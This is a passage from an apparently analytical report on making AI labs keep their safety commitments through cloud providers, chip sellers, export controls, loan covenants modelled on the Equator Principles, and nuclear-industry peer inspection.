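The earlier test for enforcement was p × H + R > L. Here p, the chance of preventing the harm, was close to zero because the data had already left and the unit had other suppliers. The decision makes sense mainly because of R, the benefit to Microsoft's reputation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the disabled services would have earned Microsoft $30 million and that calming its staff, shareholders and European regulators was worth $50 million. Microsoft would then act even if doing so prevented no harm.

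Employees had made R large. Protesters interrupted Nadella's speech at Microsoft's developer conference in May 2025 and entered Smith's office in August, after which the company fired two employees. A worker-led group, No Azure for Apartheid, demanded that Microsoft end all ties with the Israeli military. Investors were also pressing the company, and the location of the data exposed Microsoft to European privacy law. Unlike the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023, the Microsoft protesters were only part of the workforce and won only some of their demands.

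L, the income at stake, was small because Unit 8200 was one part of one ministry, and Microsoft could disable the unit's subscriptions while continuing to serve the rest of the ministry. Cutting off OpenAI entirely would cost Microsoft far more, since OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. But the Israeli case shows that a provider can disable individual subscriptions, so a lab that ran a dangerous model on a separate set of machines might lose access only to those.

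The Guardian's reporting mattered at least as much as either. Between May and September 2025, Microsoft went from finding no breach to disabling services, and the main change in that time was that journalists had named the unit, described the data and said where it was. Mass surveillance and sexualized images of real people also have identifiable victims, and the public quickly understands what is wrong. When a lab skips a test for dangerous abilities, there are no victims at first and no images to count. A provider that enforces its rules mainly to protect its reputation is least likely to act on that kind of breach unless someone inside the lab reveals it.

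Having another supplier gives a customer some protection, but moving a business takes longer than moving files. Unit 8200 apparently moved thousands of terabytes within days. A lab can copy a finished model quickly, but it also needs another provider with enough spare chips to serve its customers, and when chips are scarce it might wait months. Cloud providers therefore have more power over most labs than Microsoft had over Unit 8200. The exceptions are labs that own their data centers, as Musk's companies do.

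### Who controls the switch

An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described Microsoft's decision as evidence that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit government surveillance. The analysis described this as a new practical power that brings new responsibilities. Smith described the decision more modestly, writing that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decided what to offer its customers.

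Governments have reason to dislike depending on a supplier that can make such decisions. When the US appeals court ruled against Anthropic in September 2026, it accepted that a supplier's power to restrict its product could be a security risk. Governments with this worry will look for suppliers that promise not to interfere, as Israel reportedly did with Nimbus. The most careful suppliers may then lose the customers whose conduct most needs checking.

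Human rights groups thought Microsoft had done too little. On May 7, 2026, the digital rights group EFF, Amnesty International and three other organizations asked the company to publish its findings and suspend business relationships tied to serious abuses. According to a Microsoft shareholder proposal that IPJC (2026) published in July, severe misuse by customers suggested that the company's human rights checks were ineffective. Microsoft had published only a short summary in June, so outsiders still could not judge whether it had cut off too much or too little.

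In that summary, Microsoft promised closer review of national security contracts before signing them, regular policy reviews as conditions change, better guidance for employees and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. The review before signing may help most, because a provider can insist on answers while the customer still wants the contract and has not yet moved its work onto the provider's cloud. The employee channel could bring out the kind of information that Microsoft previously learned from a newspaper. Microsoft did not propose to start reading customers' data, so it will still depend on people who know what a customer is doing and are willing to report it.

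## Laws that would make chip sellers and cloud providers police AI developers

No law required Microsoft to check what Unit 8200 was storing, and the company confirmed a problem only after a newspaper had described the archive. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed making such checks compulsory, so that cloud companies and chip sellers would have to know what AI developers do with their products and sometimes stop supplying those developers. The US government has begun to impose such duties, but it has used them to keep computing power away from Chinese companies, and they have little to do with whether a lab keeps its safety commitments.

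### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud providers should be legally required to help regulate AI. Governments learn about frontier models largely from what the labs report, and labs have growing reasons to hide unwelcome results. Few companies can supply enough chips to train such a model, and each typically serves several developers, so a regulator could oversee many labs through a few providers. Governments already impose similar duties on airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board, and on banks, which must keep records and block illicit transfers.

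The proposal gives providers four roles:

- Securing means protecting a lab's models, data and research from theft or attack.
- Record keeping means recording who the customers are and how much computing they use.
- Verification means actively checking a customer's identity, its activities and some general properties of its AI systems.
- Enforcement means restricting the access of a customer that breaks the rules.

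A law could require a license to train any model above a certain size. When a compute provider's records showed that a customer was approaching the limit, the provider would ask for the license. If the customer had none, the provider would take a step specified in the law, such as reporting the customer or withholding machines.

Specifying how the provider must respond matters because the provider may also own shares in the lab or compete with it. Microsoft had to interpret broad wording to act against Unit 8200, and Musk never defined the harm that would make SpaceX reclaim Anthropic's computers. A precise, binding rule would leave a provider less room to spare a partner or punish a rival.

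### What a provider can measure

According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can use billing records and basic technical data about the hardware to tell what type of work the machines are doing and how much computing that work has used. It doesn't need to read the customer's data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and constantly exchanging data, whereas work for a lab's customers rises and falls with the time of day.

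A provider estimates the amount of computing by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach and the time they run. If a lab used 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent of full speed for 90 days, it would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A regulator could have compared the provider's figure with the lab's report.

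A cloud provider could not tell what data a lab had trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without direct access to the lab's code and data. This is a serious gap because testing is central to most frontier safety policies. Tests for dangerous abilities are hard to detect from outside because they use far less computing than training and look much like any other series of questions to a model.

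A provider's records would be much better evidence of a pause. If Anthropic had halted its largest training runs under its old policy, its suppliers could have confirmed the halt without seeing any of its data. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which was the one suppliers could most easily have checked.

Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could eventually close some of the gap. It keeps data encrypted while a program runs, even from the machine's owner, and can produce a signed record of which program ran. A lab could then prove that it had run a specific test without showing anyone its model. Proving that the test was a good one would be harder, since a lab that wanted a reassuring result could design a weak test.

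### Ways around the scheme

Heim and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. One is the risk to privacy, because governments could misuse the reports they receive from providers. They would limit this risk by covering only the few companies that train or run AI on a very large scale. They also point out that European privacy law protects people's data more strictly than companies' data. Foreign governments may still avoid a cloud company that reports to Washington, or demand terms like those Israel reportedly obtained from Amazon and Google.

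A lab could also divide its work among several providers. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large model required chips in one place, which limits how finely a lab can split a training run. SpaceX's trouble connecting its Memphis data center to its others suggests that splitting a run across sites is still difficult. But a lab can easily put different tasks in different places. Anthropic rents from at least four companies, so it could train a model on Google's chips and test it on Amazon's. Google would see no testing, but it could not conclude that none had happened. Only a regulator that collected records from every provider could combine them.

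Labs could move to countries with looser rules, and the scheme depends on many governments adopting it. Heim and colleagues leave the legal details of cooperation between those governments to others and describe their work as a conceptual model that is not ready to become policy as it stands.

Labs that own their data centers are the hardest to cover. The proposal would apply to them too, so that a company could not escape by calling its computing "internal." But the company would be keeping records on itself, which is close to the self-reporting the scheme was supposed to improve on. The only outside supplier such a lab usually still needs is a chip seller, and Google depends much less on one because it designs its own chips.

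### What a legal duty would add

A supplier acting alone may lose a customer without preventing any harm, because the lab can go elsewhere. A law that bound every supplier would change that. The earlier example assumed that enforcing lowered the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which made it worth $3.5 billion to the provider. The provider did nothing, because it would lose $8 billion in revenue if its machines stood idle. If no other supplier could take the lab on, enforcing might lower the chance of disaster by 15 points.

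At 15 points, the provider would avoid $9 billion of expected harm and gain $3.5 billion through its shares in the lab and $1 billion through its reputation. The total of $13.5 billion is well above the $8 billion it would lose. Even if being refused by everyone cost the lab twice as much, enforcing would still be worth $11 billion. The provider would then want to enforce even without the threat of a fine.

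If the law left labs free to switch to other suppliers, the fine on the provider would have to be at least $4.5 billion to make up the shortfall, or at least $9 billion if regulators caught only half of the failures. Either sum is thousands of times the maximum penalty a lab faces for a violation of California's SB 53.

Companies also could not waive a legal duty, because the provider would owe it to the state. A government could still decline to enforce it. OpenAI could overlook Microsoft's test in India because the joint safety board's rules were an agreement between the two companies.

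### What the US has proposed and adopted

The main American measures differ in whom they bind and what they are for.

| Measure | Who must act | Main duty | Status | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule | US cloud companies | Verify the identity of foreign customers | Proposed in January 2024; not final in the latest listings | Preventing foreign cyberattacks and other hostile uses |
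| Remote-access rule | Chip exporters and overseas data centers | Check who owns the customers, and get a license before large-scale supply to Chinese companies | In force since November 19, 2026 | Export control |
| Chip Security Act | The Commerce Department, and through it chip exporters | Track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | In the House's final defense bill; not passed by December 9, 2026 | Export control |
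| AI Overwatch Act | Chipmakers | Sell no chips of the Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months | The same | Export control |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Set up internal controls and hire outside auditors | Voluntary; signed September 29, 2026 | Safety of the signatories' own AI |

The customer-identification rule came closest to what Heim and colleagues wanted. The proposed text (Justia, 2024) would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreigners who open or keep an account. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that the rule would also have carried out part of Biden's 2023 order, which called for providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. Those reports would have covered dangerous abilities, which frontier safety policies also address. The rule would not have applied to American labs, whatever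 they trained, whereas Heim and colleagues proposed extending the record-keeping to domestic customers that used frontier-scale computing.

The Commerce Department stopped taking comments on the proposed rule in April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the department as considering them. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed one of the rule's two legal bases. The other is an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the government could still finalize the user identification requirement.

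The rule on remote access went further than the proposed one. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centers, which limits on chip exports did not prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license if they know a data center will supply a "significant volume" of computing to a company based in China or certain other countries. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. A data center that takes on such a customer after buying its chips needs a license then.

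The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance," according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, scores almost 16,000, so about 750 of them would reach the threshold. The rule counts linked data centers as one, which makes it harder for a provider to stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across its sites. A customer that rented smaller amounts from several unconnected providers would be harder to catch.

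The government has therefore accepted that suppliers can identify their customers, measure what they use and refuse to serve some of them. It says that advanced models could help an adversary build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks, dangers that labs also test for. But the rule applies to companies headquartered in certain countries, such as China, however thoroughly they test their models. An American lab that skipped every test it had promised would not be covered.

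A licensing system for all buyers would have suited safety conditions better, because the government could have asked each applicant about its conduct. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in the remote-access rule. Commerce also drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

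### Chips that report where they are

Smugglers can evade export rules by moving chips after the sale. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track the chips. The draft allows tracking through data center inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

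To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and measures how long the reply takes. Data travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most about 100 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up to make the chip seem closer.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines such delays with other server data and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China,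 but not always Malaysia from Singapore.

Checking a chip's location would not reveal what the chip is doing. A chip in Memphis would pass the check even if it were training a model whose developer had abandoned its safety policy. The bill is about location, but the same kind of software could perhaps report how many chips were working together, which would help regulators find large training runs.

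Congress was close to adopting the bill in December 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that the House had included it in the final version of its annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in it.

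### Nvidia as an enforcer

Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, so the company can decide which cloud providers grow. It has recently used this power over "neoclouds," newer cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out. They must now give Nvidia a list of their customers and each one's needs before it allocates any chips, according to Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, which relays a report in The Information. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center they were meant for is running late.

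Other conditions are about China. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). On November 30, it said it would require neoclouds outside the US to use the free Fleet Intelligence tool, but gave no start date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A new head of compliance will report to both Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

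Nvidia already keeps records on its customers' customers, verifies some of what they say and threatens to withhold supplies. It could use the same process to ask whether a lab had completed its promised safety tests. None of the reported conditions covers those tests, though a private contract might. Refusing a lab would cost Nvidia little during a shortage, since it could sell the chips to the next buyer.

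Nvidia's power over a lab would take effect more slowly than a cloud provider's. SpaceX could switch off Anthropic's computers in an afternoon, but if Nvidia refused a lab's next order, the lab would keep the chips it already had. The refusal would hurt only when the lab wanted to expand or replace old machines, and by then it might have turned to AMD's or Google's chips. Nvidia would also usually have to work through the cloud companies, because many labs rent its chips instead of buying them.

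Nvidia also has a financial interest in the labs. It joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024 and has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Amazon's later agreement with Anthropic also tied investment to computing capacity. If Nvidia refused to supply a lab that it partly owned, it could lose sales and its stake could lose value. Owning shares in several rival labs reduces this risk compared with owning shares in only one, because the others may gain when one lab slows down.

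### Nvidia's case against the controls

Nvidia has long opposed much of what Congress now wants. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against building "kill switches" or hidden access into chips, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them and customers would stop trusting American technology. This is a strong objection to letting anyone disable a chip remotely, even for safety reasons, but it applies less to software that the owner knows about and that only reports the chip's location.

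Huang has also argued that export limits give China's market to Huawei and other local chipmakers and encourage the rest of the world to build on their products. That argument mostly doesn't apply to a safety duty covering American labs, because a lab that Nvidia refused would probably turn to AMD or Google, and a law could bind them too.

The industry also objected that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America, which relayed the interview, noted that Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. Some of the trade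 group's other members may have difficulties that Nvidia does not. Still, two and a half weeks after the interview appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software. Lawmakers therefore have some reason to be skeptical when suppliers say that a check is impossible.

In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got an earlier export measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defense bill. At a hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

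By then the controls would cost Nvidia less. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Resisting the controls had also become politically riskier. US prosecutors allege that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's products, helped divert advanced technology to China, which Megaspeed denies. Huang acknowledged to senators that smuggling was happening. Nvidia began checking its customers much more closely when Congress and prosecutors were already asking why it had not done so, but it has faced no comparable pressure to ask about safety tests.

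### The White House accord

Nvidia has made one promise about AI safety, a voluntary accord with President Trump that it joined on September 29, 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI business. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and independent audits and scrutiny by each company's board. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the terms also include protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, and that Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

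Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nvidia, in policing itself, would oversee only its own AI work, which is small compared with what others do on its chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of the computing that Anthropic and OpenAI use, were not among the six companies. Giving suppliers any part in enforcing the accord would therefore take a further step.

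Outside auditors could make that step easier, because an auditor working inside a lab could see whether the lab had run a test and tell its cloud provider only yes or no. A law could then bar providers from renting more than a set amount of computing power to a lab without a current audit, just as the remote-access rule already makes them check who owns a customer.

For this to work, the auditor would have to judge the lab against specific safety commitments and be free to report a failure. A lab that chose and paid its own auditor could look for a lenient one, and an audit of its management procedures might not check whether it had skipped a weapons test. Open Magazine reported that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. If it does, suppliers could receive a usable verdict on a lab's safety or only confirmation that it was audited, depending on the details of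 the audits.

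## Bank lending rules for dams, mines and pipelines

A lab's suppliers and investors can use an outside audit to enforce its safety commitments only if a contract or law sets a consequence for failing the audit. Banks that finance large construction projects have written such consequences into their loans for more than twenty years. Under the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of rules, a borrower must submit its environmental and social plans to outside review and promise in the loan contract to follow them. If it breaks that promise, the banks can demand repayment.

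The rules grew out of a 2002 meeting in London called by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. According to Devex's *The Equator Principles just turned 15. We should celebrate their impact*, the bankers hoped a common approach would reduce the risks of damage to their reputations, unfinished projects and unpaid loans. ABN AMRO and nine other banks adopted the rules in June 2003. By June 2026 there were 126 signatories, according to *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), a review by BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks.

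### Which loans the rules cover

The current version, Equator Principles (2020), is the fourth. It covers five kinds of finance for new projects, in any industry and any country.

| Type of finance | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Project finance: a loan repaid mainly from one project's income | The project costs at least $10 million |
| Advice on project finance | The project costs at least $10 million |
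| Corporate loan for a project | Most of the loan is for a project the borrower controls, the whole loan and the bank's own share are each at least $50 million, and the loan lasts at least two years |
| Bridge loan: temporary funding until a longer loan is ready | It lasts less than two years, and the borrower intends to replace it with a loan that would qualify |
| Refinancing or purchase of a project | The original loan followed the rules, and the project is unfinished and has not changed materially |

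The rules leave out much of ordinary business finance, including shares and bonds. A mining company can also borrow $1 billion for general purposes and spend a third of it on a new mine without triggering them.

### From a risk rating to a default

Suppose a company wants to borrow $600 million from a group of signatory banks to build an $800 million dam, and the reservoir will flood the homes of 300 families. The banks first rate the project's risks. Category A projects could do significant harm that is "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented." Category B projects could do limited and mostly reversible harm, and Category C projects little or none. This dam belongs in Category A.

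The company must then assess the likely harm, including harm to human rights and the climate. It must also consult the people affected and give them a way to complain. In most countries, the banks compare the plans with the IFC's Performance Standards, which cover subjects such as resettlement, pollution and the treatment of Indigenous peoples. In 35 "Designated Countries," including the United States, national law is the minimum. The banks use a proxy instead of assessing these countries' laws themselves. According to the Equator Principles website, a country qualifies if it belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and the World Bank classes it as high-income.

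An independent consultant reviews the assessment, the consultation and the company's management plan. If the plans fall short, the company and the banks agree on an action plan to correct them. For the dam, the action plan might require the company to rehouse 150 families within a year and the other 150 before the reservoir fills.

In the loan contract's covenants, the company promises to obey environmental and social law, follow both plans and report on its compliance at least once a year. Model clauses in the Equator Principles' *Guidance for EPFIs on Incorporating Environmental and Social Considerations into Loan Documentation* (2014) also let lenders inspect the site and the company's books and speak directly to the consultant. The company needs the lenders' approval to make material changes to its plans. Independent monitoring continues for the life of the loan.

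If the company has rehoused only 100 families after a year, the banks first work with it on a remedy and agree on a grace period. If it still fails, they may declare an event of default. They can then cancel the rest of the loan, demand immediate repayment of the money already lent, and take control of the assets pledged as security. The rules allow these steps but do not require them.

### Why project loans suit covenants

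A dam takes years to build, so the banks pay out the loan in stages. The model clauses list what the company must deliver before the first payment, including its permits and the consultant's report. On sensitive projects, the banks can also tie every payment to progress, as in milestone financing, by asking first for a certificate that the management plan is working and an update on the action plan.

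The project is also the banks' main security, because a company set up to build one dam usually owns little else. If protesters block the site or a court cancels a permit, the dam earns nothing and the loan goes unpaid. Because angry neighbors can cause these losses, a project lender counts some of the harm to them as well as its own losses, which were all that a financier counted in the earlier test for enforcement.

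The companies behind the project, called its sponsors, have their own reason to follow the plans. Lenders can often pursue the sponsors for the debt until the project passes its completion tests, and after that they can recover it only from the project. The model clauses include environmental and social compliance in those tests, so a sponsor that neglects the action plan stays liable for longer.

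Calling a default is still expensive. Suppose the banks have paid out $300 million when the rehousing falls behind. The half-built dam might sell for $60 million, so a default could cost them $240 million. If they keep funding the dam, there might be a 20 percent chance that protests close it after it is finished and cost them $500 million, an expected loss of $100 million. The banks would therefore rather overlook the breach.

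Holding back the next $50 million for three months is a much cheaper response, costing the banks $1 million at 8 percent interest. If the delay got the families rehoused and lowered the chance of closure by one percentage point, it would save an expected $5 million. It might leave builders idle and push up the cost of the dam, which would reduce the saving. But a lender can credibly threaten to withhold a payment in cases where nobody would believe a threat to declare a default. It loses that option when it makes the last payment, which may be years before the project does its worst damage.

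### Who checks the banks

The same rules are much weaker when a bank breaks them. Adoption is voluntary, and the text states that it creates no rights for anyone. A family flooded out of its home could not sue a bank for ignoring the Equator Principles. BankTrack has long asked for a central body to hear complaints. The signatories' association said in 2019 that it would consider one, but its chair has since ruled one out.

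The central office is too small to police 126 institutions. It has the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, according to Equator Principles' *Our Strategy*, and members each pay £7,500 a year, less than £1 million a year in total. Every full signatory must have a sample of its loans independently reviewed at least once every three years and publish a summary of the review.

Each bank must also publish yearly figures. Standard Chartered's *Equator Principles reporting* lists 70 project loans for 2025, with 13 in Category A (the riskiest), 41 in Category B and 16 in Category C. Independent consultants reviewed all 13 projects in Category A, 30 in Category B and 6 in Category C. These figures suggest that the bank followed the procedure. But the rules don't require a bank to report how many borrowers broke their covenants, how often it withheld a payment or whether it declared a default. Outsiders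 therefore can't tell how often banks enforce the covenants, and they may not learn a project's name, because the bank needs the borrower's consent to publish it.

Competition law limits what the banks can do together. They may share environmental information about a loan they are making jointly, but each must decide for itself whether to lend. The rules also forbid them from proposing a collective boycott of a client or project. A borrower that one bank turns away can therefore try another, just as an AI lab can try another cloud provider.

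### Whether the covenants change what happens on the ground

There is fairly good evidence that loan contracts include the covenants. Business Law Today surveyed loan documents that signatories had used since October 2020 and found that they typically referred to the principles and made them part of the project's environmental standards. The survey did not check whether projects met those standards.

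BankTrack came closer to measuring conduct in 2020, when it looked at 37 projects that banks had financed under the principles in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. It looked for evidence of public consultation and of a way for local people to complain. In 24 projects, or 65 percent, it could not find evidence of at least one of these, and in 16 of those it found neither. Some companies may have consulted people and left no public record, so the result partly measures disclosure. A second BankTrack study examined nine projects in more detail, and affected communities reported that consultation was unsatisfactory and they could not get redress. Those reports concern conduct, but the sample is small and BankTrack campaigns against many such projects.

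Neither study had a comparison group. Projects with other lenders might have done worse, so the principles could be helping even though many borrowers fall short. A convincing test would match signatories' projects with other lenders' projects by country, industry and size, then compare how many families each company rehoused properly or how often it polluted a river. It would also have to account for borrowers choosing their banks, because if companies with poor plans avoid signatories, the signatories' projects will look better even if the covenants change nothing.

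### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries crude oil from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The tribe feared that a leak would contaminate its water and said the government had not properly consulted it. In 2016 thousands of people camped nearby to oppose construction. Seventeen banks, including Citi, Wells Fargo, ING, BNP Paribas and DNB, had agreed to lend $2.5 billion for the project. Many of these banks had adopted the Equator Principles.

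The 2013 version of the principles, then in force, required projects in Designated Countries such as the United States to meet only national environmental and social law, as *Equator Principles Association Adopts Equator Principles 4* (2019) explains. The pipeline's owners were not bound by the IFC's standard on Indigenous peoples, which in some circumstances calls for their "free, prior and informed consent." The banks could therefore comply with the principles while the tribe was still fighting the project in court.

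ING, BNP Paribas and DNB sold their shares of the loan in 2017. When a bank sells its share, another lender replaces it, so the borrower keeps the money and the bank that objected loses its say in how the lenders treat the borrower. Many such sales could make the next pipeline more expensive to finance, but these came too late to affect this one, which opened in June 2017 along its planned route under the lake. The sales mainly protected the three banks' reputations, much as Microsoft protected its own when it cut off Unit 8200 after the archive had moved.

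The protests had more effect on the principles. In 2017 BankTrack and its allies began a campaign to end signatories' lending to new fossil fuel projects and to protect Indigenous peoples' rights. The signatories began revising the principles in 2018 and agreed on the current text in November 2019. For projects in countries such as the United States, banks must now consider whether the IFC's standards could serve as guidance alongside national law. In any country, if a project affects land or natural resources that Indigenous people traditionally own or use, an independent consultant must compare the consultation with them against the IFC's standard.

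BankTrack's *New set of Equator Principles fails to act on indigenous rights* (2019) says the new text "fixes none of the concerns" behind the campaign. That is a little harsh, because the consultant's review is a real addition. But the pipeline's owners could have argued that a route outside the reservation did not require one. Even after a review, the bank makes the final decision. If the company negotiated in good faith and it is unclear whether the community consented, the bank may accept the result as a "justified deviation."

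### The American banks that left

In March 2024 JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo disappeared from the list of signatories to the Equator Principles. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) reported in *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* that Citi and Wells Fargo blamed a restructuring of the organization. A new company, Equator Principles Limited, had been registered that January, according to Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network*. The banks were also under political pressure from Republican politicians, who had suggested that belonging to such environmental groups could break antitrust law.

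All four banks said the principles would continue to inform their lending:

- Citi said its commitment to best practice in assessing environmental and social risks had not changed.
- JPMorgan said its own standards would stay aligned with the principles, but that it was "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals."
- Bank of America said it would keep the principles' objectives in its risk policy.
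- Wells Fargo said it would consider the principles "where we deem appropriate."

If the banks that left meant what they said, their borrowers may notice little difference. But a signatory promises not to lend to projects that don't comply, and must report every year. A bank that has left can make an exception for a valuable client without breaking a public promise. Anthropic made a similar change when it replaced its promise to pause with nonbinding goals.

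Lenders still use the principles despite the departures. Signatories closed 25 percent more qualifying deals in 2024 than in 2023, according to Equator Principles (2025). Membership has fallen from 138, and the Nordic bank Nordea left in April 2026, but new members include Germany's Commerzbank and Sweden's export credit agency.

The timing was unfortunate for AI. Lenders made $75 billion of project loans for US data centers in 2025, according to Project Finance International's *A surprising result*. Bank of America and Citi also helped arrange the $63 billion plan to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic.

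### What an AI funding contract could copy

An investor in an AI lab could copy several terms of a project loan almost unchanged. The most useful may be the rule that a dam company can't materially change its management plan unless its lenders agree. AI labs reserve the right to rewrite their safety policies, so an investor could attach a dated version of a lab's policy to the contract and require the lab to get the investor's consent before weakening it.

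An investor could also make an outside review a condition of each payment. Amazon and Google already release money to Anthropic in stages, as it reaches capacity and revenue targets. Before each payment, an evaluator acceptable to the investor could certify that the lab had run the tests in its policy and closed any gaps on an agreed list. The model loan clauses require consultants to sign a certificate entitling the lenders to rely on their reports. An AI evaluator who signed a similar certificate might be more careful, since the investor would have a stronger claim against the evaluator if the report was negligent.

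The technical standards are the hardest part to copy. The banks could use the IFC's existing rules for resettling families. When the IFC began a review in 2025, its standards had not changed since 2012, according to Bank Information Center's *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?* AI has no equivalent that labs and funders both accept, and a test for dangerous abilities can be out of date within a year. A contract would need a way to update the tests without letting the lab choose easier ones, perhaps by giving the choice to an outside panel.

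A lab also depends less on the next payment. Anthropic has enough cash to wait for a late $5 billion payment, whereas a dam company would soon have to stop building. If a lab causes harm and loses its customers, its lender can lease the chips to someone else. Nobody can move a half-built dam, so its lenders have a stronger reason to care what the borrower does.

The Equator Principles already apply to many of the data centers that labs use, but they mainly cover the buildings and their surroundings. Guidance from Equator Principles (2026) tells banks to ask about electricity, water, noise, emissions and waste. It warns that a data center's owner may not control what tenants do with their equipment, and it leaves each bank to check the center's intended purpose against its own list of businesses it won't finance. IAIA's *The Main Thing Is to Keep the Main Thing* reported that participants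 at the signatories' 2025 meeting debated whether AI data centers posed any distinctive problems beyond their size.

A bank could therefore add its own safety condition, such as financing a data center only if every lab that rents it passes an outside audit. The guidance advises banks to get involved early, because their influence shrinks as a project moves from design to construction and operation. The bank would have to write the condition into the loan before construction, and the data center's owner would have to put it in each tenant's lease. If a lab had already signed a lease without it, the owner would have no contractual right to demand the audit.

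## Insurers and safety at American nuclear plants

American nuclear operators have a financial stake in one another's safety. After a large accident at any one plant, federal law requires all of them to help pay for the damage. They also inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and share the results with an insurer they jointly own.

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants, checks whether they follow federal rules. INPO holds them to its own standards, which are often stricter. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Its 22 members include every company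 licensed to run or build a commercial plant, and their dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million a year.

### How the plants inspect one another

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Full reviews have traditionally used teams of 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other companies' plants. These reviews alternate with smaller visits, and INPO sends more people on those visits to plants with worse records. The inspectors watch operators handle emergencies in a simulator and compare the plant's maintenance, training, radiation protection and other work with written standards. They give the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and present the results to the company's chief executive in person.

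Between visits, INPO staff study operating data from every plant for early signs of decline. They sort the plants into three levels of monitoring, and those at the most intensive level need a recovery plan.

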